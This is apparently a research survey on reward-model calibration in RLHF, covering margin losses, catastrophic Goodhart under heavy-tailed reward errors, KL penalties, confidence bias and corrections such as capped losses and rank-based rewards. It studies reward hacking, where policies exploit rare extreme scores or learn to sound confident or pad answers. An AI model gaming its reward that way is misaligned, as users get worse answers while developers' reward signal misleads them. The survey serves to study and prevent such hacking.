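Suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to one response in 10,000. This affects at most 0.02% of random pairs, so it can change the ECE by no more than 0.0002, which is too little for any realistic calibration test to detect. But best-of-N with 1,000 draws has a 10% chance of including such a response, and with 10,000 draws the chance is 63%.

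*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty protects against errors in the learned reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the learned reward as the true utility plus an error. The answer depends on how quickly very high values become rare in the error's distribution. The distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential, as in a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/x³.

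If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily small. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of responses that score above t until their total probability is c/t. This adds about c or more to the average reward. The table shows the KL divergence required to add at least 10, calculated from this construction for one heavy tail and one light tail.

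| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL cost if the tail falls as 1/t³ | KL cost if the tail falls as e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make its KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily small by producing more extreme responses more rarely. In the last row, it behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so users see almost no improvement even though its average reward has risen by at least 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can happen when the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, and they call it catastrophic Goodhart.

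With a light-tailed reward, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average reward. If the error is also independent of the true utility, and the utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. A bounded reward also prevents a policy from achieving a high average reward through rare responses with extreme scores. If no score can exceed 10, a response that appears 0.001% of the time can add at most 0.0001 to the average.

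Independence is a demanding condition, and light tails don't guarantee safety without it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true utility, but is large for mediocre responses and absent for the very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then nearly all belong to mediocre responses, and stricter selection stops improving true utility. (They put the limiting utility at 0, the average for unselected responses. Their numbers actually give 1, the top of the mediocre range, but the conclusion is the same.)

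They then looked at the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three tests, but the evidence was ambiguous for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from Starling. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, about as much as best-of-N with 1.7 million draws, and would gain less than 0.03 in reward.

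The search found no sign of the catastrophe in these two models, but this evidence is limited because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and the models are small and old by current standards. The tail can also change during training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reported that the distribution of reward scores stayed the same while PPO training was stable and became long-tailed after training collapsed.

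The theorem also proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the second row of the table, the reference policy produces a response above the threshold once in a billion draws, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples would probably never see one. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. Heavy tails don't seem to explain the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured either. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that error and utility aren't independent, so responses with large errors tend to be bad. If they're right, the problem is which responses the reward model overrates, and that supports the sceptics in a different way.

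### Could a margin change the tails?

An increasing function can change the tail of a distribution without changing any ranking. For example, cubing normally distributed scores makes them heavy-tailed but keeps their order. Best-of-N picks the same responses with either set of scores, but a KL penalty works with the original scores and may fail with the cubed ones. The sceptics therefore can't rely on order alone when they move from best-of-N to policy training.

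A fixed margin shouldn't make a light-tailed score heavy-tailed. The widening can add up along a chain of comparisons, but each gap grows by a limited factor (at most 10.5 at m = 3), and multiplying a light-tailed score by a constant leaves it light-tailed. This argument only covers responses whose scores the training labels determine. The network extrapolates on unfamiliar responses, and training it to produce wider gaps might make the extrapolation more extreme.

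No published experiment appears to have trained the same reward model with and without a margin and compared the tails of the two score distributions. Meta's plot for Llama 2 covered only ordinary test data, which provides little evidence about one-in-a-million responses. A useful experiment would rescale the two models' scores to the same spread, then search for extreme scores as Kwa and colleagues did.

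Developers can also guard against heavy tails directly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a very rare response much more common more than KL does. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4, so the penalty grows as the threshold rises. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward more closely tied to the true one than KL did.

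Another option is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes PAR, a method that rewards a response with the Bradley–Terry probability that it beats a reference response. The paper attributes PAR's stability to its bounded reward. Kwa and colleagues caution that bounding the reward can distort the goal when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with profits from stock trading.

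Calibration matters for PAR because PAR uses the probabilities that a margin distorts. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one response to the reference, and 90% prefer another. A calibrated model gives them rewards of 0.60 and 0.90. A model trained with m = 3 gives about 0.91 and 0.99, so the gain in reward from moving from the first response to the second falls from 0.30 to 0.08. The bound still prevents runaway rewards, but the policy gains less reward from improving once it is slightly better than the reference.

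### The evidence from coding agents

Shum and colleagues present the most direct challenge to the sceptical view. They compared two reward models, A and B, that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

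A's calibration error was about a third of B's, but A also ranked attempts better. Its AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, was 0.095 higher. The difference in ranking had not shown up in best-of-N, which depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores of all attempts.

Shum and colleagues also argue for calibration on theoretical grounds. Let r be the reward model's score for an attempt and c the true outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy learns from r, though ideally it would learn from c. If the reward model is calibrated, r equals the average of c among attempts with that score, so attempts scored 0.7 succeed 70% of the time. They conclude that the expected policy update is then the same as with the true outcomes, and that miscalibration biases it.

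This conclusion is too strong. A reward model that gives every attempt the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but the expected update is zero because all attempts score the same. Learning from the true outcomes would still improve the policy. The argument also requires that attempts with the same score don't differ in ways that affect the update. Miscalibration isn't always harmful either. Adding 0.2 to every score can raise the ECE by 0.2, but it leaves the expected update unchanged because the update depends only on differences between scores. Errors that vary with the score do bias the update, and a margin causes such errors.

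In the main experiment, Shum and colleagues trained a coding agent with four kinds of reward and tested it on several benchmarks. One reward came from a model that selected attempts about as well as the final SWE-RM model but had a lower AUC and worse calibration.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
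| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Software tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The agent scored between a third and a half lower with the poorly calibrated model than with SWE-RM alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks used earlier, adding SWE-RM to the software tests raised the success rate from 51.8% to 54.8%.

The experiment doesn't show that calibration caused these large differences. The poorly calibrated model had only 5,000 training examples from a single source, while SWE-RM had about 100,000 from several. Models A and B both had 20,000, but from different sources and with different ratios of successes to failures. In each comparison, the worse model also ranked attempts less well. The training algorithm normalized the rewards within each group of attempts and used no KL penalty, so multiplying all the reward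 model's scores by the same positive factor would have had no effect when those scores were the only reward. These reward models learned from single attempts marked as successes or failures, without preference pairs or margins, so their ECE measures something different from preference calibration.

A cleaner test would take model B, correct its scores with an increasing function and train the policy again. Its AUC and best-of-N choices would stay the same, so any improvement would come from the corrected scale. *PEBS* (2026) comes closer to this test. Its method corrects for differences in how individual raters use the scale without changing the accuracy on pairs. In a PPO experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0, while training on the corrected reward did not. The difference in judged reward was 2.16, with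 a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. This is evidence against the claim that only ranking matters, though it comes from one policy and one reward model, and the method corrects a distortion caused by raters rather than by a margin.

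## What calibration tests have found

A margin is responsible only for overconfidence that a reward model wouldn't have had without it. Researchers have tested the calibration of many reward models, mostly ones trained with the plain loss, which provides a rough baseline. But no published experiment appears to have changed only the margin and measured the ECE, so the evidence on margins is indirect.

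### Reward models without a margin

The best-known early check is in Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, where the reward model's accuracy rose with the score gap much as it would for a calibrated model. That check covered one family of models. Newer studies cover more models and report expected calibration error (ECE) or a similar measure.

*RewardUQ* compared four kinds of reward model that estimate their own uncertainty. Two are ensembles, one of 20 small networks that share a language model and the other of eight sets of LoRA adapters (small add-on weights). The third switches off random parts of a DPO-trained chatbot 20 times and measures how much the implicit scores vary. The fourth fits a single linear layer and calculates how precisely the data determine its weights. None of the four has a margin in its loss. The paper trained all four on three preference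 datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench.

The ECE was typically below 0.10. To test the bounds on each preference probability, the framework sorts the lower bounds into bins and calculates

Σ_b (n_b / n) × max(average lower bound in b − observed rate in b, 0).

A bin with an average lower bound of 60% and an observed rate of 57% adds 3 points to the error, weighted by the bin's size. Upper bounds need no separate error figure, because the upper bound for one order of a pair is 100% minus the lower bound for the other order. The error was typically below 0.04, but it jumped for the ensemble of small networks on the largest base model, which has 32 billion parameters.

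These figures are somewhat favorable because the researchers chose each method's settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on about 1,000 validation pairs. They also trained for only one pass through the data, which limits how far the gaps can grow. A developer who selects only for accuracy might get a worse ECE from the same loss.

*RewardUQ* concludes that model size and initialization affect performance the most. It measures performance with a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the two responses' score intervals don't overlap. Starting from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs gave better results than starting from a general-purpose one. Smaller models' predictions clustered near 50%, but were slightly overconfident when they were further from it. As model size increased,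 the ranking score improved less and less, which the paper attributes to larger models' greater overconfidence.

Thies and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives four responses to each prompt, one of them correct. They turned each model's four scores into probabilities of being the best response, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. It divides e^score for each response by the sum of e^score over all four. (The formula printed in the paper omits the exponentials, and without them negative scores would give impossible probabilities.) They then pooled the predictions for all four positions, sorted them into ten bins and calculated the ECE.

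This method gives a lower ECE than a test on pairs does for the same overconfidence. Suppose a model assigns 97% to its top-scored response and 1% to each of the other three, but the top-scored response is correct only 70% of the time. The top probability is off by 27 points and the other three are off by an average of 9 points each, so the pooled ECE is 0.135. A test on pairs with the same 27-point overconfidence would give 0.27.

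Thies and colleagues plot the ECE of only the ten best-calibrated models, so their chart doesn't show how well a typical reward model is calibrated. Across the leaderboard, better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but a model could rank well on one measure and poorly on the other. The link was strongest for safety and detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. This may be because a small slip in math or instruction following makes the whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker guide to correctness.

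Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because at the same average confidence a more accurate model is less overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), a paper on calibration during reinforcement learning, likewise notes that a chatbot's ECE may fall trivially as its accuracy improves, so it also reports a calibration error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

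Thies and colleagues also found a source of miscalibration unrelated to margins. In tests on people's rankings of films and German political parties, a method that predicted each pair separately gave well-calibrated probabilities. When they converted those probabilities into one score per item, calibration became poor. Reward models always give one score per response, so they may be similarly miscalibrated whatever loss they use.

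Calibration can also differ a lot between public reward models on the same benchmark. *WildReward* reports an ECE of 2.76% for its own model after Platt scaling and 8.81% for ArmoRM. The paper attributes the difference to its use of ordinal regression, but the two models also differ in training data and many other ways.

A reward model trained without a margin can thus have an ECE from a few hundredths to about 0.10. In the earlier idealized example with equal numbers of 60%, 75% and 90% pairs, a margin of 1 produced an ECE of 0.08. An effect of that size would be hard to detect by comparing unrelated models, some with a margin and some without. A margin of 3 produced an ECE of 0.21, which should be easier to detect.

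### What one label per pair hides

Most of these tests have only one label for each pair, so they can't measure how much judges disagree about it. Suppose a model predicts 70% for 1,000 pairs and the labels agree with it on 700 of them. The ECE is zero whether judges split 70 to 30 on every pair or were unanimous on every pair and the model was wrong about 300 of them. In the first case, the 70% matches how judges split on each pair. In the second, it matches only the model's overall accuracy and doesn't identify which pairs the model got wrong.

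Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half the pairs split 90 to 10 and the other half 50 to 50, a model that predicts 70% for all of them has an ECE of zero even though it is 20 points off on every pair. This matters for conservative optimization because the policy is trained on individual responses, not on bin averages.

Two labels per pair, from independently chosen annotators, are enough to find such errors, but one label is not enough to separate them from ordinary disagreement. The test writes each label as 1 or 0, subtracts it from the prediction, and multiplies the two differences. Averaged over many pairs, this product equals the average squared error of the predictions against the true preference rates, because the random parts of the two labels are independent and cancel out. In the example, the average is 0.04, the square of 20 points.

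A more serious problem is that clear-cut benchmarks can favor a model with distorted scores over a calibrated one. RewardBench labels one response in each pair as better, even though some people may disagree. Suppose that in every pair, 75% of people would prefer the response labeled better. A reward model calibrated to those people predicts 75% and ranks every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100% and its ECE is 0.25. A model whose scores are distorted by training with m = 3 predicts 98% and gets an ECE of 0.02. Real benchmarks are less extreme than this example, but a low ECE on one shows that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on that benchmark, which may differ from how often people agree.

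Thies and colleagues describe work by Halpern and colleagues (2025), who train an ensemble of reward functions so that its combined prediction matches the distribution of annotators' choices on each pair of responses. They call this pairwise calibration. If 70% of annotators prefer response A, for example, seven of ten reward functions might score A higher. When the prediction is a share of votes, widening every function's score gap doesn't change the ensemble's calibration. A single reward model can represent disagreement only through the size of its score gap, which a margin changes.

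Testing calibration against annotators' opinions requires a dataset that keeps each annotator's judgment. Such data exist for HelpSteer2-Preference, where most pairs had three to five judgments before the researchers combined them into one label. With five judgments, the estimate of a single pair's preference rate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points when the true rate is 70%, but the errors average out over thousands of pairs.

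### Changing only the margin

The most direct test would be to train the same reward model on the same pairs with several margins, then compare preference calibration on new pairs. Each of the closest studies leaves out part of this test.

Meta's Llama 2 experiment varied the margin and little else, but it reported accuracy and the distribution of scores, not calibration. Wang and colleagues compared the plain loss, the margin loss and a weighted loss on one dataset, also by accuracy. They warn that the margin loss can stay so high on a correctly ranked pair that the model moves away from predictions it already gets right. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* measured ECE, but it compared soft targets with hard labels.

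*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a baseline called "Bradley–Terry loss with margin", which multiplies the plain loss by 1, 3 or 10 according to the difference in quality. Like the weighted loss above, it doesn't subtract anything from the score gap, so calibration results for this baseline would be little evidence about the margins discussed here.

A margin wouldn't necessarily raise the ECE, either. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), a paper on the drawbacks of more efficient training methods, analyzes how calibration error changes as the gaps between an image classifier's raw scores for different classes grow. Wider gaps increase the error in bins where the model is already overconfident, if accuracy doesn't improve, but they can reduce it in bins where the model is underconfident. The same logic applies to reward models. Suppose judges split 75 to 25 and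 training stops halfway to the gap that minimizes the loss. The plain loss then gives a prediction of 63%, and a loss with m = 1 gives 71%, which is closer to the judges' 75%. A small margin could therefore improve the calibration of an undertrained model, even though it would worsen the calibration of a fully trained one.

A good experiment would therefore report the average confidence, accuracy and ECE at each margin. It would also apply both the sigmoid and the margin link to the gaps. If the ECE rose with the margin under the sigmoid but stayed low under the margin link, the distortion would be mostly in scale, as expected under the second of the four views. If it rose under both, the margin would have caused damage that a known link can't undo. A few thousand pairs would be enough to detect the larger effects. On 1,000 pairs in ten equal bins, sampling error alone gives a perfectly calibrated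 model an ECE of about 0.03, well below the 0.21 in the idealized example for m = 3.

### Confident errors after preference training

Tests of chatbots provide related evidence, though they measure a chatbot's confidence in its own answers, not preference calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered about 22,000 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. The paper measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens, and counted wrong answers with at least 95% confidence as confident errors.

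The table shows results before and after training. The columns for confident answers show what share of answers with at least 95% confidence were right, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Confident errors, before | After | Confident answers right, before | After | ECE, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
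| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

The base models were rarely more than 95% confident, and when they were, they were nearly always right. After training, confidence that high was far more common and a much weaker sign of a correct answer. The chat format explains only part of the change. When given bare questions without it, three of the trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models.

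In Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 with public checkpoints, the number of confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after fine-tuning on example answers, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. DPO added the most errors, but the number had already quadrupled before it began, and the other two stages use no preference pairs. These results are more mixed than the paper suggests. Its title and argument blame alignment training in general, and its theory focuses on the unbounded gaps of preference optimization.

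Huang and colleagues then tested a bound on the score gap. Their loss for a pair is

−log σ(min(Δ, M)),

where Δ is the DPO score gap and M is a cap. Once the gap reaches M, widening it no longer reduces the loss. The cap is at most 3.8, which corresponds to a preference probability of 98%, and it is lower for prompts on which the reference model's first token is more uncertain.

The cap does nearly the opposite of a margin, because it removes the pressure to widen gaps between pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The capped loss also has an attractive property that the paper doesn't discuss. If judges disagree about a pair, the best gap is the smaller of M and the log-odds of their preference. With M = 3.8, an 80% preference still gets its calibrated gap of 1.39, and the ordinary sigmoid correctly converts gaps to probabilities for every preference up to 98%. The cap only changes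 the result for pairs with nearly unanimous labels, whose gaps would otherwise keep growing.

The main test trained an instruction-tuned Mistral model on 3,000 preference pairs for up to ten passes.

| Passes | DPO: accuracy | DPO: confident errors | With cap: accuracy | With cap: confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 47.5% | 1,612 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 47.5% | 1,610 |
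| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 47.6% | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 47.6% | 1,480 |

The cap helps when training goes on for too long. At eight passes, it prevents 35% of the confident errors and nearly 4 points of lost accuracy, but after one pass it prevents only 2% of the errors. The model had 1,615 confident errors before this training, so one pass of ordinary DPO hardly added any, and a developer who stops there has little need for the cap.

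Varying the cap with uncertainty seems to make little difference. In a smaller test on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed cap produced 142, and nine versions of the variable cap produced between 138 and 143 each.

The effect on ECE is less clear. In the long experiment, ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 even with the cap, although accuracy stayed the same and confident errors fell. But the paper's ECE figures are inconsistent, so the error counts are safer evidence. One table gives an ECE of 0.282 and another gives 0.377 for what appears to be the same one-pass DPO run, with 1,630 confident errors.

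The paper also has the closest thing to a calibration test of a fixed margin. It trained the same starting model with SimPO, using a margin of 1, and compared the result with DPO and the capped loss after one pass. The last column gives average confidence, calculated as accuracy plus ECE on the assumption that each model is overconfident in every bin.

| Training | Accuracy | Confident errors | ECE | Implied average confidence |
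|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 1,615 | 0.357 | 83.5% |
| DPO | 47.1% | 1,641 | 0.378 | 84.9% |
| SimPO, margin of 1 | 45.4% | 1,687 | 0.390 | 84.4% |
| DPO with cap | 47.7% | 1,580 | 0.361 | 83.8% |

SimPO has the worst ECE and the most confident errors, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of its margin because SimPO also drops the reference policy and averages over tokens. Huang and colleagues blame the missing reference policy for the damage. SimPO also raised average confidence by less than DPO did, and nearly three quarters of the increase in its ECE comes from lower accuracy.

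Even a clean result here would provide little direct evidence about reward models, because these experiments didn't use a separate reward model. A reward model with inflated gaps between scores could make a policy more confident by pushing it harder toward the highest-scoring responses, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Reward models that favor confident answers

Reward models can also make chatbots overconfident by preferring answers that sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this preference by adding confidence scores to responses from RewardBench. They had reward models rate each response twice, once with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) and once with a random low one (0 to 3). The models they tested consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether the response was the good or the bad one in its pair.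 When the good response had a low confidence score and the bad response had a high one, the models chose the bad response much more often than before.

One of the models was ArmoRM, which had the ECE of 8.81% in the *WildReward* test. That figure doesn't measure the bias, because ordinary benchmark pairs don't contain two copies of a response that differ only in stated confidence. Another was Tülu 2, a chatbot trained with DPO and used as an implicit reward model. Standard DPO has no margin, so the bias can occur without one.

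This fault differs from inflated gaps, which exaggerate a preference that judges really have. Here the model rewards confidence regardless of correctness, when confidence should raise the score of a right answer and lower that of a wrong one. Recalibrating the gaps can't correct this, because the confident version of a wrong answer would still score highest and best-of-N would still pick it.

Even a reward model that is well calibrated to preferences may have this bias. If people tend to prefer assertive answers, the model will predict that they do, and a policy trained on it will learn to sound sure. A margin could make this worse by causing the reward model to overstate a mild preference for confidence. If 55% of judges prefer the assertive version of an answer, a reward model trained with m = 3 would predict that 83% do.

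To see whether the bias reaches the policy, Leng and colleagues asked chatbots to state their confidence before and after reinforcement learning with PPO. The trained versions mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. Leng and colleagues conclude that PPO makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, its ECE fell after PPO on four of six datasets. In all four cases accuracy rose by more than the ECE fell, so the model's confidence probably rose too, but by less than its accuracy. The Mistral model's ECE rose on five of the six datasets, by at most 0.017.

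Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. One trains the reward model further on pairs of identical responses, teaching it to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. The reward is then

score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5),

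with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above the average earns an extra 0.8 for claiming 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 point below loses 0.8 for the same claim. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the ECE of Llama 3 8B was 0.173 with ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the first remedy and 0.046 with the second, and accuracy rose slightly with both. The second remedy treats a score above average as a sign that the answer is right, so it still relies on the reward model to tell good answers from bad ones.

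Later methods avoid that reliance where software can check the answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* describes one from 2025, RLCR, which adds a Brier score penalty to the reward for a correct answer. Because the Brier score is proper, a chatbot minimizes its expected penalty by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected penalty is 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.36 for saying 95%. According to the paper, such methods improve calibration but often reduce accuracy somewhat, because they train the answer and the stated confidence together.

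## Whether a KL penalty still works on distorted scores

The strength of a KL penalty depends on β relative to the score gaps, so a margin that widens the gaps also weakens the penalty. Developers can fully correct for this by raising β if every gap is too wide by the same factor, but a margin stretches some gaps much more than others.

### A uniform stretch

If a reward model multiplies every score by c, the training objective becomes

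c × average score − β × KL = c × [average score − (β/c) × KL].

The factor c outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best, so multiplying the scores by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Multiplying β by c undoes this effect.

The developer doesn't need to know c to correct for a uniform stretch. Trying several values of β and keeping the best policy corrects for it, and so does adjusting β until the KL divergence reaches a chosen target. Temperature scaling therefore adds nothing for a developer who tunes β in either way.

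The equivalence holds for the best policy under the objective, which training may not reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studied reference resets, in which the developer periodically makes the current policy the new reference. If each of k rounds reached its optimum, the result would match one round with β/k. But in the paper's experiments, resets gave a higher true reward than a lower β, so the result also depends on the path training takes.

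### A margin's stretch

The figures below are calculated from the earlier formula for the best gap, not measured on a trained model. The odds columns show how much the best policy at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other one.

| Judges who prefer the response | Gap, m = 0 | Gap, m = 3 | Stretch | Odds multiplied by, m = 0 | Odds multiplied by, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
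| 60% | 0.41 | 2.32 | 5.7 times | 2.25 | 104 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.08 | 2.3 times | 81 | 26,000 |

The distortion stretches the weak preference by a larger factor, so no single β can correct both rows. Raising β to 1.16 brings the 90% preference back to 81 but leaves the 60% preference at 7.5 instead of 2.25. Raising β to 2.86 brings the 60% preference back to 2.25 but lowers the 90% preference to 5.9.

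The sizes of the score gaps can cause problems under a KL limit even when the reward model is trained without a margin. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies users who want different things but whose choices all train one Bradley–Terry reward model. It compares the users' average satisfaction with the best that any policy within the KL limit could achieve. In the worst case, the shortfall can grow exponentially with how decisively the users choose. Without a KL limit, it grows no faster than the square of that decisiveness. This is probably because a limited policy has to weigh responses by the size of their score gaps, while an unlimited one only has to pick the top-scoring response.

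### What the common corrections restore

Suppose a policy sees two kinds of prompt equally often, and each prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. On the first kind, 60% of judges prefer the better response, and on the second kind 90% do. With calibrated scores and β = 0.5, the average KL divergence is 0.35. In the other rows, β is set to give the same KL divergence. The last column compares each policy's improvement over the reference policy with that in the first row, using the calibrated scores as the true reward.

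| Scores | Better response, 60% prompts | Better response, 90% prompts | Improvement in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| m = 3, only β retuned | 80% | 95% | 97.5% |
| m = 3, divided by each prompt's spread | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| m = 3, passed through a sigmoid | 87% | 91% | 92% |

Retuning β restores the overall strength of the penalty. The policy still moves too far on the weak preferences and not far enough on the strong ones, but this reduces the improvement by only 2.5%. The margin does little harm here because the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

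Normalizing over a batch subtracts the batch's average score and divides by its standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect the best policy, and the division uses one number for every prompt, so the result is the same as retuning β. This is convenient for a developer who switches between reward models with different scales, but it doesn't change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

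Dividing scores by each prompt's spread, as GRPO does, gives weak and strong preferences the same weight when a prompt has only two responses. Here the policy loses 11% of the improvement as a result, with or without a margin. The table uses the spread among the reference policy's responses, but GRPO uses the spread among the current policy's. As one response comes to dominate, that spread shrinks and the normalized gap widens, which weakens the KL penalty further. Ackermann and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops this normalization, so the sizes of the gaps matter again.

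In the sigmoid row, the reward for a response is the probability that it beats the worse of the two, much as PAR scores a response against a reference response. The margin has already inflated those probabilities, so the policy treats the two kinds of prompt almost alike. With calibrated scores, the sigmoid would lose less than half a percent of the improvement. Using the margin link in place of the sigmoid would do equally well here.

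The example favors the margin by assuming that the weak preferences are correct. If 60% of judges prefer a padded answer that is actually worse, the policy pads 69% of the time with calibrated scores, 80% with the margin and a retuned β, and 99% with the margin and β left at 0.5. A reward model's mild biases look the same as other weak preferences, so the margin amplifies them too.

### Replacing scores with ranks

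A more drastic correction discards the sizes of the gaps. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace each score with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. They draw and score 100 reference responses for each training prompt. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a new response is the share of those 100 that it outscores, with ties counting half. With 100 samples, there is a 95% probability that all the estimated ranks for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones.

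They call this rank a calibrated reward, which isn't the same as preference calibration. A response with a rank of 0.9 outscores 90% of the reference responses, but judges might barely be able to tell the difference.

Applying any increasing function to the scores doesn't change their ranks. Ranking therefore removes all of a margin's distortion as long as the margin hasn't changed the order of responses to the same prompt. If it has, as in the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, the ranks contain the same mistake.

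Ranks also make the effect of the KL penalty much more predictable. When a prompt has very many possible responses, the ranks of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the best policy's KL divergence and its win rate against the reference policy, as scored by the reward model, then depend only on β and on any function applied to the ranks. With the plain rank as the reward and β = 0.1, their formulas give a KL divergence of 1.3 and a win rate of 90% on every such prompt.

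At that setting, no response becomes more than about 10 times as likely as before. A response with an abnormally high score and a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 could rise only to about 1 in 1,000, so ranks, unlike raw scores, protect against heavy-tailed errors. The drawback, also listed in the GRPO row of the table, is that the policy moves just as far on a prompt where judges are nearly indifferent as on one where they agree.

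To test for miscalibration, Balashankar and colleagues took 10 random prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset and plotted the scores of 100 reference responses to each against their ranks. If the scores had matched the ranks, the points would have fallen on a diagonal line. On most prompts they were well off it, by an amount that varied between prompts.

This is weak evidence about overconfidence. A reward model with perfect preference calibration would also fail the test on any prompt where the responses are about equally good, because its scores would be close together while the ranks would still run from 0 to 1. The plot does show that the spread of scores differs between prompts, so a single β restrains the policy more on some prompts than on others. The reward model had no margin in its loss, so the spread can vary without one.

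The training results are more useful. The policies and reward models were based on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, and a reward model based on the larger PaLM-2 M judged the policies' responses. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, PPO with ranks won more often at a given KL divergence than PPO with raw scores, IPO and two methods that imitate best-of-N. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was about level with the best of these methods. It also roughly matched a version of GRPO with a fixed reference policy.

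For chatbots that will answer by best-of-4, the researchers applied an exponential function to the ranks so that training concentrated on the highest ones. This raised the best-of-4 win rate over the best competing method by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries. Together these results suggest that the order of the scores gives a policy much of what it needs from a reward model, though they don't show how ranks compare with well-calibrated scores.

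The paper also reports that ranks reduce reward hacking, which is harder to accept. The researchers added a phrase such as "Sure" to the start of the preferred responses in the training data, then moved it to the rejected responses in a test set. The ranked reward models stayed more accurate than the ordinary ones. But the paper proves that ranking preserves the order of the scores, so apart from ties it can't change which response in a pair scores higher. The difference must come from another part of the procedure, perhaps separate training of the ranked models.

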